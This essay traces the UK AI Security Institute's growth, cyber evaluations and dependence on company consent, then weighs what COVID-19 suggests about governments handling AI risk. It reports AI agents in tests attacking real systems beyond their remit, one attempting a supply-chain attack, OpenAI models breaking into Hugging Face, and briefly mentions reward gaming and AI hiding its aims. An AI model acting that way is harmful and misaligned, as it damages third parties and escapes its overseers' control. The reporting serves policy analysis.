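In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched, ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that companies train on huge amounts of data and adapt to many uses. In its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government promised to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI. Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the main motive seemed to be faster economic growth, which was a fair reading at the time.

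Within two months, safety had become the main focus. On 18 June the government put Ian Hogarth in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". According to Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, one of his main jobs was to advance safety research before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain would host.

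The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, just over six months after the taskforce was first announced. Leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

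The institute continued after the government that created it lost the July 2024 election to Labour. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. He said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's work on the risk that people might lose control of AI grew, although the new name suggested a retreat from it. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

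### Hiring at the speed of a start-up

Tech Monitor reported in June 2023 that the government had copied the design of the Vaccine Taskforce, which could decide and invest faster than government normally allows. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, much as Kate Bingham had reported to the prime minister on vaccines. He described his team as a start-up inside government.

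When he arrived, the ministry employed one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 more, and by May its technical team had passed 30, according to its progress reports. Some were senior people from the companies whose models it was going to test. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind, became chief scientist, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, became chief technology officer.

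AISI advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, far above the usual civil-service scale. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that an AI company would still pay more. Money therefore can't explain why people joined AISI. Many recruits believed that AI was dangerous, and a government job gave them access to models from several rival companies at once.

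By 2025 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, a £66 million annual budget, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Bloomberg called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In Cowen's terms, Britain built state capacity before needing it, which the United States had failed to do at the CDC's test laboratory.

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal independence and ministers could redirect or close it. It also gets much of its information from the AI industry and recruits from it, two features that Stigler associated with regulatory capture. The government tried to limit the most obvious conflict of interest by having Hogarth give up his investments in AI companies.

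AISI's publications so far don't look like the work of a captured agency. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But AISI needs a company's consent for its next test, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company, and outsiders can't see what it might have decided not to publish.

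### Tools, tests and grants

In spring 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, free to the public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers now use it, including some in the United States. They also credit AISI with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release, though that figure comes from the annual report of AISI's own ministry.

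Statements from the companies offer some evidence that these findings made a difference. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had restructured some of its safeguards after British testers found a general way around them, and OpenAI described fixing weaknesses that AISI had reported. Companies had good reason to fix flaws that government testers found in private, since it would be much more embarrassing if criminals found them after release.

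AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023 the best models could complete fewer than one in ten of the cybersecurity tasks that AISI rated as suitable for an apprentice. Two years later they completed about half. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish alone had been doubling roughly every eight months, and in 2026 AISI found that it was doubling faster. Its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. They needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later.

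In July 2026 AISI compared the best models that anyone can download with the best that companies keep on their own computers. On cyber tasks, the downloadable models performed about as well as company-held models released four to seven months earlier. Governments can use this gap for planning, because once a company's model can carry out a certain kind of attack, defenders have perhaps half a year before criminals can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

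AISI also funds research elsewhere. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects and had £27 million to spend, including money from outside partners. This is little compared with AI companies' budgets, but few governments had funded this kind of research.

### A test that lasted one use

The most recent large test shows how good the institute has become and how hard it is to keep up with AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber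 Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

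Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but an attacker who can retry for $168 doesn't need to succeed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Henry de Zoete, who now runs the institute, wrote that his team had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

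AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* says so explicitly). The results are relevant if someone steals a model or bypasses its safeguards.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it about a week later. OpenAI had already put the model in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, and AISI's results, published on 1 December, supported that rating. British testers had therefore examined a very dangerous capability before the public could buy the model, which is more than any government managed with the coronavirus. But British officials had no legal say in whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release.

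### An accident in the laboratory

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during testing. The testers had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI later examined why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on.

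The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, then resumed most of the work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other testers had similar accidents. In July, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

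Critics of gain-of-function research fear this kind of accident. The episode suggests that expert staff are not enough to make a government body safe. But AISI found and published its own mistake, and made its main repairs in about two months. By contrast, in 2020 the FDA had to learn from the press how badly the CDC's test kits were failing.

### Testing by permission

Sunak had said before Bletchley that companies should not mark their own homework, but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. Testing was therefore voluntary, and it started slowly. AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but Politico reported in April that most leading companies had still not given it pre-release access. Relations improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

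The access stopped in September 2026 because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said the reason was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as the second Anthropic model in a month that AISI had not received.

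The Trump administration changed its mind after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but several important models came out around that time. It also exposed a weakness that British legislation could only partly fix, because if Parliament banned a company from selling an untested model in Britain, the company might still sell it everywhere else.

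Labour had promised such a law. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but in the King's Speech that July, which sets out legislative plans, the government promised only to look for appropriate legislation. Ministers then postponed a bill several times. The press attributed the delays mainly to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration and a dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel companies to share models.

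The institute has not been asking publicly for that power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help companies agree on good practice and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". This approach may be sensible for a body that depends on cooperation, and good practice can later become law. It also fits the pattern of Operation Warp Speed, since setting up an institute that gives companies free expert advice doesn't require defeating an industry lobby.

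### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was much smaller than the UK institute, with about $10 million in initial funding. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff threatened to resign over his appointment because of his links to effective altruism.

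In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and removed "safety" from its name and mission. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security and foreign AI systems. It kept working with the British institute, and in July 2026 the two jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading American models. AISI's October paper lists among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the same American body under a third name.

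By July 2026, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners. In October, a presidential task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

So the government with the smaller institute was doing more to control the companies. This was mainly due to jurisdiction and political will, and had little to do with expertise. The companies are American, and the president was prepared to pressure them. It is unclear whether these orders made anyone safer, because an administration may decide who can use a model to protect its own networks, to favour its friends, or both.

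### Supporters and sceptics

Rationalists and effective altruists took the institute seriously from the start, which suggests they thought government could do something useful. Within hours of Hogarth's appointment, a LessWrong post directed readers to the taskforce's form for people interested in working there. Christiano joined its advisory board before he went to the American institute. In 2025 AISI's alignment team published its research agenda on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work. Researchers from AISI and Redwood Research, a safety group in Berkeley, also wrote together that year about how to contain an AI system that might be trying to cause harm.

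Outsiders complained that the communities had too much influence. A September 2023 Politico article described how "doomers" from Silicon Valley were shaping Sunak's plans, and critics worried that remote dangers would draw attention away from present ones such as discrimination. The complaint is at least good evidence that a small group with expertise and a clear request could influence a government quickly.

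That is close to Jan Kulveit's hope that a well-informed adviser would be in place when politicians panicked. ChatGPT caused a mild panic in early 2023, and Hogarth and his colleagues had a proposal ready. Sensible advisers in Britain were more effective by 2023, although Soares had doubted that they would be much more effective even by 2041.

Soares was less impressed by what followed. Before Bletchley, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Soares reviewed the responses and was glad that the government had asked, but considered none of the policies adequate to the danger. Sceptics like him accept that a government can hire clever people, but doubt that it will stop a powerful company from doing something profitable, which AISI has never had the chance to try.

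A simple calculation shows how much that doubt matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would cause a disaster, that testers would recognise 80% of such models, and that a company would hold back half of the models the testers warned about. Testing then lowers the risk from 10% to 6%. Better tests that recognised 95% of dangerous models would lower it to 5.25%. If the tests stayed the same but a law made companies hold back 90% of the models testers warned about, the risk would fall to 2.8%.

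Legal power without expertise would achieve much less. If every company had to obey an inspector who recognised only one dangerous model in ten, the risk would fall from 10% to 9%. Britain therefore had good reason to build the expertise first, because assembling a team like AISI's takes years, while Parliament can create a legal power with a single act. Parliament had not passed such an act three years after the Bletchley summit.

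## How far the pandemic resembles AI governance

The UK AI Security Institute has never had to stop a company from doing something profitable, so its record can't show whether governments could. People who doubt that governments could do this often cite the pandemic. How much they can infer from COVID-19 depends on how similar managing a pandemic is to governing AI.

### Experience, warnings and consensus

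*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), written during the first wave, compares the pandemic with a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes very powerful over years and institutions have time to react. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, uses Paul Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades, so people would notice AI's effects well before the economy doubled in a single year.

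A slow takeoff could be safer because institutions would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that they had a serious problem. Krakovna argued that they had the same three advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. SARS had taught some useful lessons, but few institutions adapted them to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Most Western governments did not stock up on protective equipment, despite years of warnings from experts and at least a month's warning from China. As late as March 2020, many people still called the virus "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical.

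She expected all this to happen again with AI, where the danger is less tangible. People might dismiss each advance as not real AI, and calling for early action would seem like panic while dismissing the risk seemed prudent. She concluded that unless institutions became more competent before general AI arrived, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Her point about experience needs qualifying, because Taiwan and South Korea had suffered badly from earlier coronaviruses and did apply the lessons in 2020. Most of the countries that failed to learn had only seen other countries go through those outbreaks. This offers little reassurance about AI, because no country has yet had an AI disaster of its own to learn from.

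Krakovna added more examples after the Omicron variant appeared. Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and Britain banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading in both countries. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, and that accidents with weaker AI might prepare them for stronger systems.

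OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of that hope. The White House was monitoring the incident within days (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). About ten weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. By November, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of at least four states had opened inquiries.

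Officials noticed this warning quickly, but opening an inquiry is much easier for a government than imposing a rule that costs companies money. People also disagreed about what the warning meant. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that both AI companies' security and the government's regulation of them are deeply flawed. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the models "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

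### Wei Dai's worry about politics

Krakovna's pessimism was conditional on institutions not improving, but Wei Dai, who had greatly overestimated COVID-19 deaths, was "just pessimistic". He replied that AI risk would become politicised and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. He therefore thought that making institutions more competent would require large reforms of democracy itself. Political dysfunction is so well known, he argued, that somebody would already have fixed it if there were an easy way to do so.

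Krakovna agreed that institutions are very hard to improve. She thought powerful but limited AI might offer a new way to improve them, though she was unsure how well that would work. The pandemic had made her only slightly more pessimistic about AI risk, and Wei Dai had already been pessimistic, so for both it mainly added detail to existing views.

American polls from autumn 2026 give some idea of how far Wei Dai's prediction has come true. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI rules (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For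 Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). Most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) reports that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it, while Quinnipiac's analyst thought independents were siding with the Democrats. Americans were divided mainly over China. Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind China, and Trump's voters cared especially about staying ahead. Senators disagreed about this too at the September hearing.

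Wei Dai was right that AI would become a political dispute, but so far Americans disagree more about the downsides of caution than about whether the danger exists. That is better than in 2020, when party affiliation was a good predictor of how dangerous Americans thought the virus was. Krakovna expected less agreement at this stage.

Telling a pollster that AI is dangerous takes no effort, though. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that people rarely name AI as an issue unless prompted. About 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the risk of losing control of it. That number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months, but only about three members were pushing for safety even to their own disadvantage.

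### Shah's three differences

Rohin Shah summarised Krakovna's essay in his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He agreed that governments could have handled the pandemic better but thought it differed from a slow takeoff in three important ways.

One difference was that the pandemic brought problems nobody in office had dealt with before. In an earlier epidemic, for example, a country short of masks could buy them from one the disease had not reached, but in 2020 every country needed masks at once. Shah expected AI's effects on society to be new as well. But he thought the reasons an AI might work against its makers' intentions would stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so researchers could study them in advance.

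He also expected governments to have more time to respond to AI than they had with COVID-19. Most institutions took about two months to act on the virus, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a pandemic but would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI were spread over several years. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis that forces governments to decide quickly.

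Finally, governments in 2020 had to limit the damage from a virus that was already spreading, whereas the aim with AI is never to release a dangerous system. Shah thought the right comparison was with what governments did to prevent pandemics before COVID-19. He did not know whether they had handled prevention badly, given what they knew at the time.

Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, attacked the claim about novelty. He could not think of any missing fact that had stopped governments from preparing, and he listed five failures that involved nothing new:

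- the FDA hampered efforts to expand testing
- hospitals were slow to start reusing protective equipment, although it was clear that they would soon have to
- governments waited three weeks too long to order lockdowns
- the media played down the risk
- the CDC and the WHO made misleading statements

Shah conceded that these failures counted against his first difference and edited his comment to say so. He kept the other two.

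Krakovna challenged the third, pointing out that governments can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah answered that they can't eliminate pandemics altogether. Later policy on gain-of-function research supports Krakovna, since the United States did not suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

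Krakovna compared the response after January 2020 to a takeoff that lasts months, and thought general readiness before 2020 was a better guide to one that lasts years. This distinction is a good answer to Shah, because governments had years to buy masks and mostly did not. It also partly answers a reader named Matthew, who thought a sudden pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. He expected AI's effects to become as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that people would see the effects, but doubted they would conclude that far more powerful systems were coming. She imagined someone saying, "I don't see my household robot trying to take over the world".

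How much researchers can learn from weak systems also depends on what counts as having encountered a problem. In a well-known experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Shah observed that if the problem is defined as this boat's behavior on this level of the game, fixing it will not help with anything more dangerous. But if it is defined as AI systems sometimes failing to do what people want, he said, researchers have already encountered it, and solving it would solve almost everything. He saw no obvious way to settle which description was right.

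Shah was optimistic only compared with others in this debate. He was prepared to defend the claim that, in a slow takeoff, the chance of human extinction was below 80% and probably below 50%. He reasoned that governments could agree not to build powerful AI if nobody could make it safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's group, have since drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

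### The two problems compared

One of Kulveit's critics added three differences: people find a virus fairly intuitive (though Kulveit had seen policymakers struggle with exponential growth), masks and closed borders cost much less than the equivalent measures against AI would, and a virus cannot fight back intelligently. The table combines these points with the evidence on how governments behaved. Its last column shows how each difference affects the chance that governments handle AI well, compared with how they handled the virus.

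| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI | Effect for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to decide | Probably years, unless takeoff is fast | Better |
| Clarity of harm | Full hospitals and daily death counts | The worst harms have not happened yet | Worse |
| Expert agreement | Wide agreement by March 2020 that the virus was deadly, but disputes over remedies | Experts disagree about the size of the danger itself | Worse |
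| Actors to control | Billions of people | A few leading companies, with others some months behind | Better at first |
| Industry interests | Most firms wanted the virus gone, and vaccine makers profited from ending it | Some of the richest firms profit from going faster | Worse |
| Rivalry between states | Competition for masks and vaccines, but nothing to gain from infection | The United States and China each fear falling behind | Worse |
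| Threat to the state | Small, and many governments gained power | Could weaken a government's own control | Better, unless it starts a race |
| Prior experience | SARS, MERS and several flu pandemics | Small accidents only | Worse |
| Adversary that adapts | The virus evolved but could not plan | A capable system might hide its aims or recruit allies | Worse |

Six of the nine differences make AI harder to govern than the pandemic, but the count is a poor guide because any one difference could outweigh all the others. The main reason for hope is the small number of companies involved, since governments would not have to persuade millions of people to stay at home in order to slow the development of AI.

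A government could suppress COVID-19 even if some people disobeyed its rules, since cutting transmission by about 72% was enough to make an epidemic shrink. But if a single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, every company would have to comply. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of obeying a rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 59% with five companies and only 12% with twenty. Full compliance therefore gets much harder to achieve as more companies learn to build powerful systems.

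One reader of Krakovna's essay argued that a slow takeoff might be more dangerous than a fast one, because the builders of a safe AI would not be far enough ahead to protect anyone from the unsafe systems that followed. Governments would then have to prevent those systems or shut them down quickly.

### How far to revise an estimate

The value of the pandemic as evidence is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that governments are capable of handling AI well. She then learns that they failed at something, such as testing in February 2020. If capable governments would have failed with a probability of 0.5 and incapable ones with a probability of 0.9, her estimate falls to

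(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

Next she learns of a success, such as Operation Warp Speed. If capable governments would have succeeded with a probability of 0.6 and incapable ones with a probability of 0.3, her estimate rises to

(0.122 × 0.6) ÷ (0.122 × 0.6 + 0.878 × 0.3) ≈ 22%.

She ends up roughly where she began. Someone who had heard only about the tests would stop at 12%.

Whether the pandemic made an observer more pessimistic depends on what they expected beforehand. When Wei Dai asked the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2020 whether it had made him more pessimistic, Ngo said it had made him a little more optimistic. He explained that several countries were coping well, that he had not been sure democracies could impose lockdowns, and that he had expected food shortages that never came.

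People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Raemon's list has five failures. If they were independent, the probabilities above would cut the estimate from 20% to 1.3%. But if they all had one cause, such as a general habit of waiting until a danger is obvious, they would count as a single failure and the estimate would be 12%. The right estimate is between the two, since the FDA and the CDC belonged to the same department under the same president, while newspapers and hospitals made their own decisions. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines are not fully independent successes either, because they used the same technology and benefited from much of the same earlier research.

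Critics of government also tend to pick cases because something went wrong. Suppose a government attempts five tasks and a critic reports one that it failed. If the same probabilities apply to each task and the results are independent, a capable government would have about a 97% chance of failing at least one, and an incapable government would almost certainly do so. A reader who knows only that the critic found a failure should therefore lower her estimate that the government is capable from 20% to 19.5%. Defenders of government who pick out Warp Speed because it succeeded make the same mistake. A fair test would require choosing the tasks before looking up the results.

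The differences in the table affect this calculation in two ways that people often confuse. If AI is a harder problem, the starting estimate should be lower, whatever happened in the pandemic. If AI is only a different kind of problem, the pandemic is weaker evidence in either direction. For instance, if governments able to handle AI would still have had a 0.7 probability of failing at testing, the failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%. A pessimist can't consistently argue both that AI is unlike anything governments have faced and that their record on COVID-19 proves how they will handle it.

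### Which cases to compare with

The starting estimate usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to predict from. In the example, the choice of starting estimate matters much more than the two pandemic cases, which together would raise a 5% estimate to 5.5% and a 40% estimate to about 43%.

The LessWrong post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* deliberately ignores the details of AI and uses a very broad reference class, humanity's usual response to a possible crisis. In its view that response is neither a catastrophe nor a triumph, so it advises readers to discount any plan that needs an unusually competent civilisation, such as a ban on AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do). It calls AGI policy "useless" for making AI safe unless governments become far more competent, and puts its hope in imperfect technical fixes. By the same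 reasoning it concludes that rationalists and effective altruists worry too much about AI.

A reader replied by imagining two worlds. In the first, partly safe AI leads to a good outcome in 48% of cases and partly unsafe AI leads to a bad one in 49%. In the second, AI kills everyone or does something worse in 97% of cases. Preparing for the typical outcome makes sense in the first world, but in the second there is nothing to prepare for, so people should work only on the few cases where humanity survives. The reader suspected that the real world was closer to the second. Ordinary crises cannot show which world is closer to the real one, because none of them could have killed everyone.

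Shah showed that the same event can easily support the opposite conclusion. Humanity reduced deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone who relied only on such broad comparisons should predict that people will also prevent the worst effects of AI, and that humanity will survive with some serious damage. Shah offered this argument, which he did not believe, as a reply to people who list civilisation's failures and predict another.

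Narrower reference classes also lead to different conclusions. Governments have a mixed record on new diseases, a poor one on restraining profitable industries, and a better one on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. AI resembles all three in some respects, so anyone who relies on only one should explain why the others do not apply.

### From low competence to technical work

Many people who think governments have only a small chance of handling AI well conclude that effort should go into technical research instead. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* thought this belief explained why technical work gets much more energy and money than policy, although the commenter expected policy to reduce the risks more.

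The conclusion does not follow from the low estimate alone, because a donor or researcher should care about how much difference extra effort would make. *The current bottleneck* reports estimates of the risk of an AI takeover by Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research. He put the risk at about 45% if things continue roughly as they are, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures into practice, and about 7% under a strong, well-enforced international agreement. He has since reduced his estimate of the benefit of such an agreement. On the original figures, raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.38 percentage points, whether the chance starts at 2% or 50%.

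A low chance of success matters more directly when technical and policy work affect each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers find good safety methods in time and a 10% chance that governments act well. The table shows how much a one-percentage-point increase in either chance would add to the chance of a good outcome.

| What a good outcome requires | Chance of a good outcome | One more point for research adds | One more point for government adds |
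|---|---|---|---|
| Either success is enough | 37% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Both successes are necessary | 3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

A low opinion of government favours technical work if either technical or policy success is enough, but it favours policy work if both are necessary, for instance because companies will not use expensive safety methods unless a law makes them. *The current bottleneck* quotes Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, in a way that suggests both are necessary. He thinks companies could avoid much of the problem by doing about 40 things that are already known and not very hard, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them they will do.

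MIRI reached a similar conclusion, even though Soares had argued that governments would probably waste a warning about AI. MIRI (2024) explains that an international agreement had long seemed so obviously difficult that the group placed much more hope in technical solutions. It changed its mind in 2023 because it had become less hopeful of finding those solutions in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as the group's new top priority.

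A government's openness to outside influence is also separate from its competence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How we failed* notes that American rationalists had little effect on pandemic policy, although Open Philanthropy funded a health security centre with presumably close links to the main public-health agencies. In Britain, LessWrong had some influence through a single reader, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. The post also credits its own circle with influencing Czech policy. These are anecdotes from people describing their own side, but they suggest that access to the right person can matter more than an agency's general quality.

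Policy work is also neglected, which is one of Open Philanthropy's tests for a cause. Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, a research group, and found too little policy advocacy and public communication. *The current bottleneck* estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also cites a count showing that the European Commission held 84 senior-level meetings on AI with industry in 2023, 12 with civil society and one with academics. CeSIA's head has an interest in the conclusion because, as he acknowledges, his organisation does this kind of advocacy.

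Advocacy is slow, however. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. If powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time for that, though slow research faces the same deadline.

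Other good arguments for technical work do not depend on governments being incompetent. A cheap safety method can spread without a law, because companies may adopt it for their own benefit. Many researchers would also make poor lobbyists. One reader of MIRI's announcement thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core technical problem, and that it was therefore much too early to give up on it.

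Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented from the group's new priorities in a footnote to the announcement. She wanted MIRI to keep doing substantial research but to aim more of it at questions that regulators need answered, such as how to measure whether a system is safe. She also expected that, over the following one to three years, persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than new regulation.

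## Can governments enforce a ban but not detailed rules?

Thiergart wanted MIRI to help regulators write better safety standards. Other people who fear advanced AI doubt that governments could apply such standards well, but think they might be able to enforce a cruder measure, such as a ban. A regulator who refuses too many heart drugs causes deaths, but the same habit of refusing might save lives if an AI system could kill everyone.

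### Two readings of the same pandemic

In a 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from COVID-19. Yudkowsky asked what rule of thumb people could have used to predict that the FDA would stop hospitals from using their own tests. The best he had found was to expect "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", with officials doing exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. He thought it more likely than not that any particular government would prepare for advanced AI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007.

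Ngo suggested that the pandemic had also shown governments to be very willing to restrict new technologies, "even at colossal expense", to avoid a small risk of large harm. If so, they might also restrict AI. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He replied that hospitals' virus tests were a well-established technology, and that governments so afraid of new technology should have banned gain-of-function research, which they had not. Ngo said he was not making a forecast but showing that Yudkowsky had chosen only the pessimistic interpretations. He asked what could have led anyone to predict the lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't realised lockdowns were an option.

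Ngo later named nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering as other technologies that strong opposition holds back. He conceded that even roughly rational opponents would have made banning gain-of-function research a priority. So even by his account, governments may restrict the wrong things.

His reading still changes what the complaint about the FDA implies for AI. Critics say its officials fear blame for approving a harmful drug much more than blame for keeping a useful one off the market. An official with the same bias would hesitate to allow an AI system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and few people would call that over-cautious. But officials learn to fear blame from accidents that leave survivors to blame them, and extinction would leave none. They may therefore become careful about chatbots that harm teenagers but not about extinction.

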